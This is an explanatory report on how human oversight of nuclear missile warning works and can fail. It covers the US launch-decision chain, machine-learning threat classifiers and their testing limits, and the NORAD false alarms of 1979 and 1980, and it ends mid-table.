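# How human oversight of machines can fail in nuclear command, control and communications

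## How a missile warning reaches a president, and where people stand in the chain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures, sensors, command posts and communication links that the leaders of a nuclear-armed state use to learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The American version has grown piece by piece since the 1950s and now consists of an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

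Machines do much of the work of missile warning, and did so long before anyone proposed adding artificial intelligence. People take part at several points, and a political leader makes the final decision. But a leader can make that decision without having real control over it. Suppose a president is told that an attack is under way, and has only a few minutes before the missiles land and no means of checking the warning. If the warning is false, leaving the decision to the president does little to stop the error, because nothing available in those minutes would reveal it.

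Governments keep secret many of the details that determine how close real arrangements come to that case. The US chain is the best documented. Public knowledge of it comes from Pentagon handbooks, congressional papers and the recollections of former insiders. These sources establish the general order of events well, but the timings and the course of any particular call are reconstructions.

### What the system has to do

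The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain what each one covers:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and adversary forces and about events such as missile launches.
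- Planning: preparing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to launch, to stop or to disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

In a crisis, Cortino and Murphy add, these would blur together.

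One requirement governs all five. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never launch or detonate without that order or by accident. Specialists call this "always/never". The two halves conflict, since many measures that make a launch harder also make a prompt response less certain. Read literally, the "never" half covers only unauthorised launches and accidents with the weapons. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the order is still valid, and a system that carries it out as intended has met both halves of the requirement. Protection against that mistake has to come from the warning side of the chain.

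### From a rocket's heat to a confidence report

A missile warning starts with US satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, puts detection about a minute after launch in his timeline of a Russian attack (*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, 2019). No one has to trigger this step. The satellites send their data to ground stations for processing. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) says the stations immediately forward the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, warns of attacks on North America. STRATCOM, in Nebraska, is responsible for the nuclear forces.

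People become involved once the data reach these centres. The Department of Defense divides early warning, which means detecting launches and judging whether they are an attack, into four steps. *Surveillance* is the sensors' detection and reporting. *Correlation* combines the sensor data with intelligence. During *warning*, automated displays show the event, and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. *Assessment* is the judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, it depends partly on the NORAD commander, who judges whether the sensor information is valid.

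*Defensive Watch* (1985), written by a serving Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the same work during the Cold War more concretely. Sensors transmitted launch data automatically. NORAD's command director then contacted sensor sites around the world at once, and a radar operator who reported a missile also said how confident he or she was in the report. The chain therefore carried both a machine's output and a person's opinion of it.

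In Blair's more recent timeline, early-warning teams must state within minutes whether their confidence that missiles threaten North America is "no", "medium" or "high". Medium or high sends the matter to the president, so "no" would normally keep it from getting there. This gives a few officers at a warning desk more practical power to stop a false alarm than anyone later in the chain, although public promises of human control focus on the president.

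These officers consider more than the data. According to Knight-Boyle, a call to the president becomes more likely if intelligence supports the warning, and especially if the United States is already in a crisis with the country concerned. This is sensible, because an attack without a preceding crisis is improbable. But it also makes the officers more likely to pass on a false alarm during a crisis, when it would do the most harm.

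### The threat conference

Command centres judge a warning together in an emergency call known as a threat conference. The US system had three levels of conference in 1980. The lowest, the Missile Display Conference, was routine. According to the 1985 article, the Pentagon's command centre opened this call with NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles at the time, and NORAD's director told the others whether the launch threatened North America. The next level, a Threat Assessment Conference, brought in more senior officers, and the highest, a Missile Attack Conference, would have brought in the president.

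Recent accounts use different names but describe a similar process. Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that it starts at the bottom and moves up in steps, with more senior people joining as the information becomes clearer. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip most of the steps and bring in the president immediately.

Accounts differ on how the president would receive a missile warning. Greg Weaver, a former official of the Joint Staff, described a fixed procedure in which the Pentagon's centre contacts the White House Military Office, which connects the president to a secure line. Blair thought the first word might instead be a direct call from STRATCOM's commander, possibly to the president's mobile phone. On a private call, the president would hear only one person's reading of the data, without the chance for somebody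 from another command centre to object, as they could on a conference line.

### The second sensor

A rule called dual phenomenology requires an attack warning to be confirmed by two independent sources that rely on different physical effects, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, because a natural event that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. For example, sunlight reflected off high clouds might resemble a rocket's heat on an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo.

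The radars are in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, and they detect missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. By then, in Blair's timeline, the president has already joined the call and heard a first briefing. The independent check therefore arrives during the president's deliberation and need not be complete before the president hears of an attack.

The rule does not physically lock the weapons either. The 1985 article reported that no significant action followed until a second source had verified a sighting, except when there was "early, substantial single-source evidence". Knight-Boyle writes that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the ground radars could add any evidence.

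Agreement between satellites and radar can establish that missiles are in the air, but neither type of sensor can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. The sensors are also independent only until their data reach shared computers and displays. A fault there can show an attack that neither satellite nor radar detected, as a faulty chip did in 1980.

### Briefing, decision and order

If the warning stands, STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat, explains the possible responses and their consequences, and makes a recommendation. Meanwhile, computers update the predicted impact points as radar data come in. The Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior advisers join the call if anyone can reach them in time. Blair notes that some have failed to join in exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the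 president asks for their views.

Most of the options a president can choose from were prepared years earlier. Military planners choose targets, match weapons to them and have lawyers review the result. They condense the plans into a short menu, which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase called the "football". STRATCOM can build a small new option during a crisis, but not a large one in the time an incoming attack would leave. Sources disagree about what the briefcase holds. Knight-Boyle includes secure communications equipment, while the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* lists only war plans and options.

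The president receives a spoken judgement of confidence and a list of prepared responses. The president can ask questions, but the public accounts mention no way to examine the sensor evidence independently. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress that a president may always hold fire and keep gathering information. They also accept that a short window raises the risk of miscalculation, because it leaves less time to consult and weigh the alternatives. They recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly and improving the warning and advice the president receives.

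When the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference, run by a senior officer at the Pentagon's command centre. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves who is speaking, but not that the warning is true.

Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order to launch nuclear weapons, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on the authority to launch nuclear forces. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

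The Pentagon's centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and broadcasts it to the forces. Each crew takes codes from a safe and compares them with those in the message. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control a squadron of fifty missiles, and at the set time each crew turns its keys to "vote" for launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. This protects the "always" half of the requirement against a dead, absent or unwilling crew, but it also means that doubt among the crews has almost no effect.

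The crews could hardly form a well-founded doubt, because they can check whether an order is authentic but not whether the attack that prompted it is real. Human error higher in the chain can also complicate authentication. Blair wrote that he knew personally of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. After launch, nobody can recall or disarm the missiles.

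### Why a false warning could matter so much

All this would be much less dangerous if leaders always waited for the first detonation, which would confirm that the attack is real. Under launch on warning, a state instead launches nuclear missiles on evidence that an attack is under way, before any warhead lands. The argument for doing so starts with missiles in fixed silos, which an adversary can locate and could destroy. A state that wants to be sure of using them has to launch them before the incoming warheads land, or make the adversary believe that it would.

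US officials prefer the term "launch under attack". Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy analyst, defines this as the option to fire after Russian missiles have launched but before they destroy their targets, which is the same as launch on warning. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the official usage assumes warning from several independent sensors. They still call the term misleading, because no attacking warhead has exploded at that point.

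The policy has divided American insiders for decades. The National Security Archive (2019) contrasts the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought it could strengthen deterrence, with Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, who attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Defenders point out that a president would not be obliged to use the option and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They can add that submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president could wait. Blair (2007) was less reassured, describing much of the decision process in both Washington and Moscow as a "quasi-automatic" way of going to war by checklist.

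As its defenders point out, the procedure doesn't force anyone to launch, but it requires anyone who wants to keep that option to decide before the best evidence arrives.

### Other countries

Much less is publicly known about systems outside the United States. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the Russian system as similar to the American one in that it is vast, decades old, and under a single decision-maker. Russia's published doctrine of November 2024 lists receiving data on ballistic missile launches among the conditions that bear on nuclear use. Outside analysts describe Russia's posture as launch on warning or launch under attack, often without distinguishing the two.

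China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace. It has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but the US government believes it may be moving towards launch on warning and cites China's new missile silos as evidence. Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese missile-force officer, Yang Chengjun, who said that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. One retired officer's remark is weak evidence of policy, though it is consistent with the silo construction.

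India's arrangement is collective, at least on paper. Only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and an Executive Council advises it. India also has a no-first-use policy, but some analysts argue that it is building the means to launch on warning. They point to missiles stored in sealed canisters, which allow crews to keep warheads attached. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under its prime minister, but Saltini and colleagues treat the Strategic Plans Division beneath it as the real authority on nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command centres close to their political capitals, so a single strike or failure could do disproportionate damage. Outsiders must largely infer how either country would handle an ambiguous warning in the very short time missiles take to cross their border.

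### What would count as control

"Human in the loop" means that a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. "Human on the loop" means that the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. Both terms describe a person's place in the process, but we can infer little from them about what that person knows or can do. The missile crews, for example, are in the loop because nothing launches until officers turn their keys, but they cannot check the warning, and one crew's refusal does not stop the launch.

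"Meaningful human control" roughly means control by a person who has adequate information, enough time and a real ability to refuse, but states have not agreed on a definition. Most of the debate has taken place in United Nations talks on conventional weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Su and colleagues report that Russia rejects any discussion there of "meaningful" control or of degrees of human involvement, that Britain thinks the right involvement varies with context, and that the United States prefers to speak of appropriate human *judgement*. For nuclear weapons, the United States has set itself a stricter standard, which requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The word "informing" extends this commitment to the warning desks. Scholars differ as well. Cortino and Murphy explain "human in the loop"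 in terms of who bears authority and moral responsibility for lethal force, and a person can bear both with very little information.

The working test used here has three conditions, and no state has adopted it as law or doctrine:

1. **Information.** The person has evidence, beyond the machine's own conclusion, that would give a wrong assessment a fair chance of showing itself as wrong.
2. **Time.** The person has long enough to obtain that evidence, understand it and consult others before the decision takes effect.
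3. **Ability to refuse.** The person can reject the assessment, and the rejection actually stops or changes what happens next.

The first condition cannot require certainty. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that early warning almost never provides it, so almost no human decision would meet such a requirement, and the test would be useless. The evidence can also come from sources other than sensors, such as knowing that relations are calm or that an attack of the reported kind would make no sense. People have often been better placed than warning computers to weigh this kind of information.

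The test gives different results for different people in the American chain. The president has the strongest right to refuse, but gets the evidence second-hand and late. A missile crew has little more than an authentic order. NORAD's officers are closest to the sensors and can stop an alarm by reporting no confidence in it. Their control therefore depends mostly on how well they can tell a true detection from a false one, and on how much of that work software has done before they look.

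## What AI does in nuclear warning systems, and why it is hard to test

Older software for sorting missile warnings applies rules that engineers wrote, so an engineer can trace an output back to the rule behind it. Most current AI instead uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to a large set of examples. The program can pick up patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, but its behaviour on an input unlike the examples is hard to predict.

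Some AI systems are publicly known to be in service, and officials have announced plans for others, but many of the uses discussed are analysts' guesses about what militaries probably do.

### Automation already in service

Missile early warning has long relied on rule-based programs, according to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Planners preferred these programs because the same input always gives the same output and people can verify the reasoning.

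The basic task is signal processing, which here means picking out a rocket's heat from sunlit cloud, fires and electronic noise. Sensor fusion then combines readings from different sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. These data used to be stored in separate systems. NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so it is unclear how much Pathfinder contributes to warning of a nuclear attack.

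The best public evidence that machine learning already handles US missile-warning data comes from a contractor. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted new ground software, FORGE, for a squadron in Colorado that processes data from infrared warning satellites. Its developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack". Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that accepted the software, described it as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention AI. SciTec has a commercial reason to use the term "AI/ML", which could mean anything from a small statistical filter to a deep neural network.

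### What officials have announced

Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, he spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the adoption still lay ahead. When his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, opened the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, he listed AI and NC3 among the things the Pentagon was modernising, Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Correll did not specify what AI would do in NC3.

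Most of the examples officials give are mundane. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) includes several, none of which involves judging whether an attack is real. Cotton wanted help with intelligence products and with keeping track of his own forces. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted software to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using past data to plan maintenance before equipment fails.

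A Pentagon request to industry in September 2026 comes much closer to that judgement. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software would merge live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst or, through "automated workflows", directly to other machines. The plan covers space and missile threats in general, and the Pentagon has not labelled it part of NC3, but a working version would be an obvious candidate for the warning centres.

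### What analysts infer, and the special case of language models

Mishra and Reiner add a longer list of uses. Image recognition could track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Predictive programs could estimate the risk of escalation from troop movements and weapons deployments. Language software could scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They write that militaries already "often" use language software this way, but they cite an academic article rather than an official account, so the claim belongs with the inferences.

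Language models that summarise intelligence can affect a nuclear decision even if they are not part of NC3. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. An officer judging an ambiguous launch will consider what intelligence reports have said about the country. Suppose a language model has condensed forty of those reports into one page and left out the one that explained the launch as a scheduled test. The omission can mislead the officer even if the warning system itself contains no AI. The American promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president is difficult to apply here, because almost any intelligence summary might eventually inform the president.

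Summaries are also harder to test than classifications. A tester can count how often a program labels a cloud as a missile, but to grade a summary, someone has to read the original reports and decide whether a missing caveat mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends that US agencies adopt a standard way to evaluate AI for NC3, including its tendency to confabulate, or present false statements as fact.

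### One classifier, step by step

The best-documented example of threat classification is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a program for the American infrared warning satellites. A "track" is a series of detections that seem to come from one moving object. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that Space Force personnel handle more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. Operators routinely dismiss these false tracks, and hardly any come close to being a warning of attack.

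A classifier of this kind works as follows:

1. **Sensor data.** A satellite records bright spots in a series of infrared images, and software links them into a track.
2. **Features.** The program turns the track into dozens of measurements, such as its speed, altitude and pattern of motion.
3. **Score.** It combines the measurements into one number, which is higher the more the track resembles past missiles. Engineers set the formula beforehand by fitting it to logged tracks whose true cause they know.
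4. **Threshold.** It compares the score with a cut-off that people have chosen.
5. **Alert.** A track above the cut-off goes to the operator as a possible missile. The program removes the rest or marks them as doubtful.

Sodders reported that, in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the program could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. If it performed as well in service, operators would still see about 240 false tracks for each real one. The Space Force planned to start using the program in early 2025.

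Accounts of the last step differ. Sodders described a reduction in the false events that operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still show an operator a track that did not look like a real missile, so that a person could decide. The difference matters for human control because an operator can notice a real missile that the program has misjudged only if the program still shows the track.

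### What moving the threshold does

Some harmless events score as high as some real missiles, so any cut-off will produce some errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scores of harmless events follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the scores of real missiles follow one centred on 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the satellites pick up 6,500 harmless events a month.

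| Threshold | False alerts per month | Missiles missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.2 (one every five months) | 159 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 nearly eliminates the false alerts but makes the program miss about one missile in six. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once requires better sensors or a better program, which would move the two curves further apart.

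A program can miss some missiles and still detect an attack. If it misses each missile independently 16% of the time, it would flag about 84 in a salvo of a hundred. The danger is that the misses share a cause, such as a new type of missile that the program scores low. If all hundred are of that type, it may miss all of them.

The right threshold for an alert depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that an event is real, *M* the harm from missing a real one and *F* the harm from a false alert. The alert is worth passing on when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). At the first desk, a false alert takes a little of an operator's time. If a miss is ten thousand times worse, the program should pass on anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being real. For a president considering a launch, a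 false alarm could do at least as much harm as a missed attack, so *p* would have to be at least 50%. It would have to be far higher if submarines could still retaliate after a real attack, because waiting would then do less harm. A single threshold therefore cannot suit the whole chain, and choosing the thresholds requires judgements about war and deterrence that engineers have no special authority to make.

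The same trade-off makes claims of improved accuracy harder to interpret, because a military can use a better classifier either to reduce false alarms or to look for fainter missiles while keeping the number of false alarms constant. SciTec emphasises detection in its announcement, saying its software is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system" so that it detects more and stealthier threats sooner. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

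### Why test results do not settle the matter

Engineers can test fairly well whether a program recognises a rocket, because data on missile launches are plentiful. US sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 launches worldwide in 2025, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2026). Iran alone fired over 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in that year's twelve-day war, many of them in salvos.

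Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on a country with a modern warning system, so AI developers have no recorded data showing what such an attack looks like across all the sensors, or how it differs from a large conventional strike, a test or a fault. They have to fill this gap with simulated attacks, which contain guesses about how the attacker would behave. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, distinguishes between detecting a launch, which AI may do well, and judging whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

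A classifier can also fail when conditions change. Stengel said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear, so the program has not been trained on a new weapon until developers add it. Whiting reports that China is developing hypersonic glide vehicles and an orbital bombardment system that could approach from any direction to evade early-warning radars. In a war, an attacker might also jam or destroy some of the sensors. Mishra and Reiner list safe operation with degraded communications and the shortage of military training data among the problems that remain difficult.

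The confidence score is also hard to check. A score is well calibrated if events that get 90% turn out to be real nine times in ten. To test this, a tester needs many events with that score and must know what each one really was. That is feasible for "this is a missile", but for "this is a nuclear attack" the tester has no positive cases, so a score of 90% would rest on the developers' assumptions. Machine-learning programs can also give high scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. An officer who reads "90%" on a screen cannot tell whether test results support that figure.

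An adversary may also be trying to fool the system. An adversary who learns roughly what the program looks for can try to make an attack appear harmless, make something harmless resemble an attack, or tamper with the data. An average error rate from ordinary conditions is of little use here, because the adversary will pick the conditions where the program does worst. At the 2025 panel that Trevithick covered, Neuman said that if the data are corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is sound. He concluded that a human must be in the loop. But a human who sees only the output can't tell whether it is sound either, and needs evidence from another source to catch the corruption.

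### Three hundred clean years

The rule of three, a short statistical calculation, shows that a long record without a false alarm can prove little about rare events, even though such a record is the most natural evidence of reliability.

Suppose false warnings of attack occur at random at a steady average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then e^(−*rn*). If we see none, we can reject as too high any rate that puts this chance below 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so after *n* years without a false warning, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*.

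Ten years without a false warning are therefore compatible with a rate of about one every three years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per century, a system would need about 300 years without a false warning. If one occurred during that time, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7 and the requirement would grow to about 470 years. Even one per century may not be low enough, since it gives a 55% chance of at least one false warning in an eighty-year lifetime. The true rate may be far lower than the upper bound, but the record is too short to show that.

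The same arithmetic applies to other claims of reliability. In March 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in two years and three months. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to four losses every three years.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but modern software changes. SciTec promised four more major deliveries of FORGE within 24 months, with continuous improvements in between. Strictly, each new version starts a new record, and six months without a false warning rule out only rates above six a year. Engineers can reasonably argue that most of the old evidence remains valid after a small change, but the record cannot confirm that judgement about the software.

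One way to avoid the 300 years is to test the parts separately. Suppose the satellites and the radars each give one ten-minute false warning a year, independently of each other. Their false warnings would then overlap by chance about once in 26,000 years. But if one in a hundred of the satellites' false warnings comes from a fault that also corrupts the radar data, both will show the same false attack about once a century. The 26,000-year figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. This is a reason for caution about sensor fusion, because software that merges satellite and radar data before anyone has looked at them separately could introduce such shared faults.

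### What simulation can add

A computer can run through 300 simulated years in a short time, but the resulting bound on the rate of false warnings applies only to the simulated world. The real rate is the rate from causes the simulator includes plus the rate from causes it leaves out. More runs reduce the uncertainty only about the included causes. The false alarm of 1980 came from a faulty computer chip, and a simulator that modelled only missiles, clouds and sunlight would never have produced it.

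Simulation is still valuable for finding faults. Testers can feed in garbled messages, switch off a satellite, or present a missile type deliberately left out of the training data to see whether the confidence score falls as it should. They can also simulate attacks, replay years of recorded sensor data containing real clouds and malfunctions, or run a new program on live data beside the old one without passing on its alerts. Replaying old records comes closest to shortening the years of testing needed, since thirty years of archives provide thirty years of evidence about the conditions that occurred in them. But if engineers used the same archives or simulator to train the program, a good result may only show that it has learned their peculiarities.

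The false-track classifier discarded no real events in its trial, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders did not report. The rule of three works for counts as well as years, so the upper bound on the share of real events the program would discard is 3 divided by the number of real tracks. If half the tracks were real, the bound is 0.006%. If the trial had the same mix as daily operations, with one real event per 1,200 false ones, it contained only about 83 real tracks, and the program might still discard as many as one real missile in 28.

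### What Strategic Command measures

The US military quantifies the reliability of parts of its nuclear command system. One of the few public descriptions of how it does so is SI 526-01, an internal instruction of June 2020 that Strategic Command released after a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026) examined the instruction for the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

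The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the reliability of "command and control procedures", which it defines as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon when directed. The estimate covers the period from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding, authentication and unlocking the weapon. The services also grade certain radio links to the missile fields as "green" if they work 99% of the time and "red" if they work less than 96% of the time.

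This measure covers only what happens after the decision. Hayes points out that the related calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes that somebody has properly issued a valid order. A launch in response to a false alarm could therefore get a perfect score, though Hayes does not put it this way. The measure covers only part of the "always" in the "always/never" requirement.

The instruction is about testing weapon systems, so this is not a lapse in it. Strategic Command may have separate, secret standards for testing its warning systems. But the public record contains a defined measure of whether crews will carry out an order, and no comparable measure of whether the order will rest on a true warning. This is partly because the services can send crews practice messages as often as they like and count the failures, but can't stage a nuclear attack to see whether the warning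 system recognises it.

Hayes also found that the instruction contains no measures for AI. He would add detection accuracy, rates of false positives and false negatives, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and the timing of exchanges between people and software. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the document since 2020. He worries more that precise-looking figures create an "illusion of control" that could make a president more willing to act. This is a conjecture about psychology, and the instruction contains no evidence for or against it.

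### Would AI reduce false alarms?

The case for AI starts with the mistakes the existing system makes. Human analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of satellite and radar data during a crisis, and a tired operator with thousands of false tracks to dismiss will also make errors. The fair comparison is therefore between people using the new software and people using the existing software. Agahi describes four ways AI could help, some more convincing than others.

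The first is to filter out objects whose speed, shape and altitude do not fit a missile. The false-track trial supports this directly, at least for routine clutter. It has less bearing on false warnings of attack. An 80% cut in daily false tracks might not change the rate of these warnings, because they are so rare and may have different causes, such as a fault further along the chain.

AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. A poor match would be a good reason for doubt, though a new type of missile would also match poorly. A good match is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because it indicates only that the object is probably a missile of a certain type, not what it carries or why someone fired it. Exercise data that entered the live system by mistake would also match very well, because it is meant to look real.

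Detecting faulty equipment is perhaps the most promising use of AI in warning systems. Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. A program that learns a sensor's normal behaviour could flag readings that no real missile would produce. Engineers can test the program by deliberately breaking equipment, without needing examples of nuclear attacks. It can also run separately from the warning software, so that its own failure need not create a false warning of an attack. Some of the benefit might come from ordinary error-checking, without machine learning.

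The remaining proposal is to gather more evidence for each alert by combining sensor data with intelligence. Software could find a test announcement, a notice closing an area of sea, or a second satellite's view faster than a person could. This would help an officer who wants to challenge an alarm, provided that the sources are independent, because five reports based on the same satellite detection are still one piece of evidence.

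Combining everything into a single score can also lead officers to count political tension twice. They already take a warning more seriously when relations with the country are tense, and they may not know that the software has raised its score for the same reason. A display that showed the sensor evidence separately from the political background would avoid this, but it would take longer to read.

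On the public evidence, AI can probably filter out much of the routine clutter and could catch some equipment faults. Nobody has shown that it lowers the rate of false attack warnings, and the rule of three suggests that nobody could show this from experience within a working lifetime. If AI filtered out the clutter well, operators would see fewer false alarms, but those that remained would be harder to recognise as false because they would have the speed, altitude and heat signature of a real missile.

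## The burden of checking an alarm

Officers need a reason to think a warning of attack is wrong before they can reject it. The work, time and independent evidence needed to find one make up the warning's verification burden. In 1979 and 1980, American warning computers several times falsely reported large Soviet attacks, and declassified files show in unusual detail how officers discovered the errors. The computers were not AI, but the officers had the same problem as anyone who has to check an AI's assessment. Their screens showed missiles on the way, and they needed evidence from another source to tell whether the missiles were real.

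### The test attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on the live warning display at NORAD's command post in Colorado. The system automatically sent the same warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, which is the main part of Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

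NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the alarm was false, so they began the procedure for responding to a mass raid. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display showed what they would have expected from an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The Pentagon's command centre called a Threat Assessment Conference.

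Doubts about the alarm began within a minute. Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, and officers there noticed things that could not have happened in a real attack. At about the same time, NORAD staff saw that the warning satellites were working normally. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything, although the screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Brown wrote that less than six minutes after the first alarm, the officers had conclusively judged it false.

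Some aircraft had taken off by then. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) lists ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, which left without him. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better information than Kimball, but he also had a reason to play the incident down.

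The accounts also differ on timing. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. Brown may have given the time until the conference reached its judgement, and the Foundation the time until NORAD's formal assessment. According to a National Security Archive headline, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". Every other account contradicts this conclusion, so the headline probably omits a "no" by mistake.

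Nobody established how the test data reached the live display, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, had already complained that Brown's memo was "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened.

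Brown also told Carter in the memo that a new rule about connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly on 6 March. Staff recognised both errors at once, in the second case because all users had received 72 hours' notice of the test.

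### The faulty chip of June 1980

The false alarms of June 1980 started in a device that only relayed messages. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a chip in the device began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

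NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it received its data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody acted.

Another false missile alert began on 3 June at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with Brown's report to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD chronology (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980).

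| Time after first display | Event |
|---|---|
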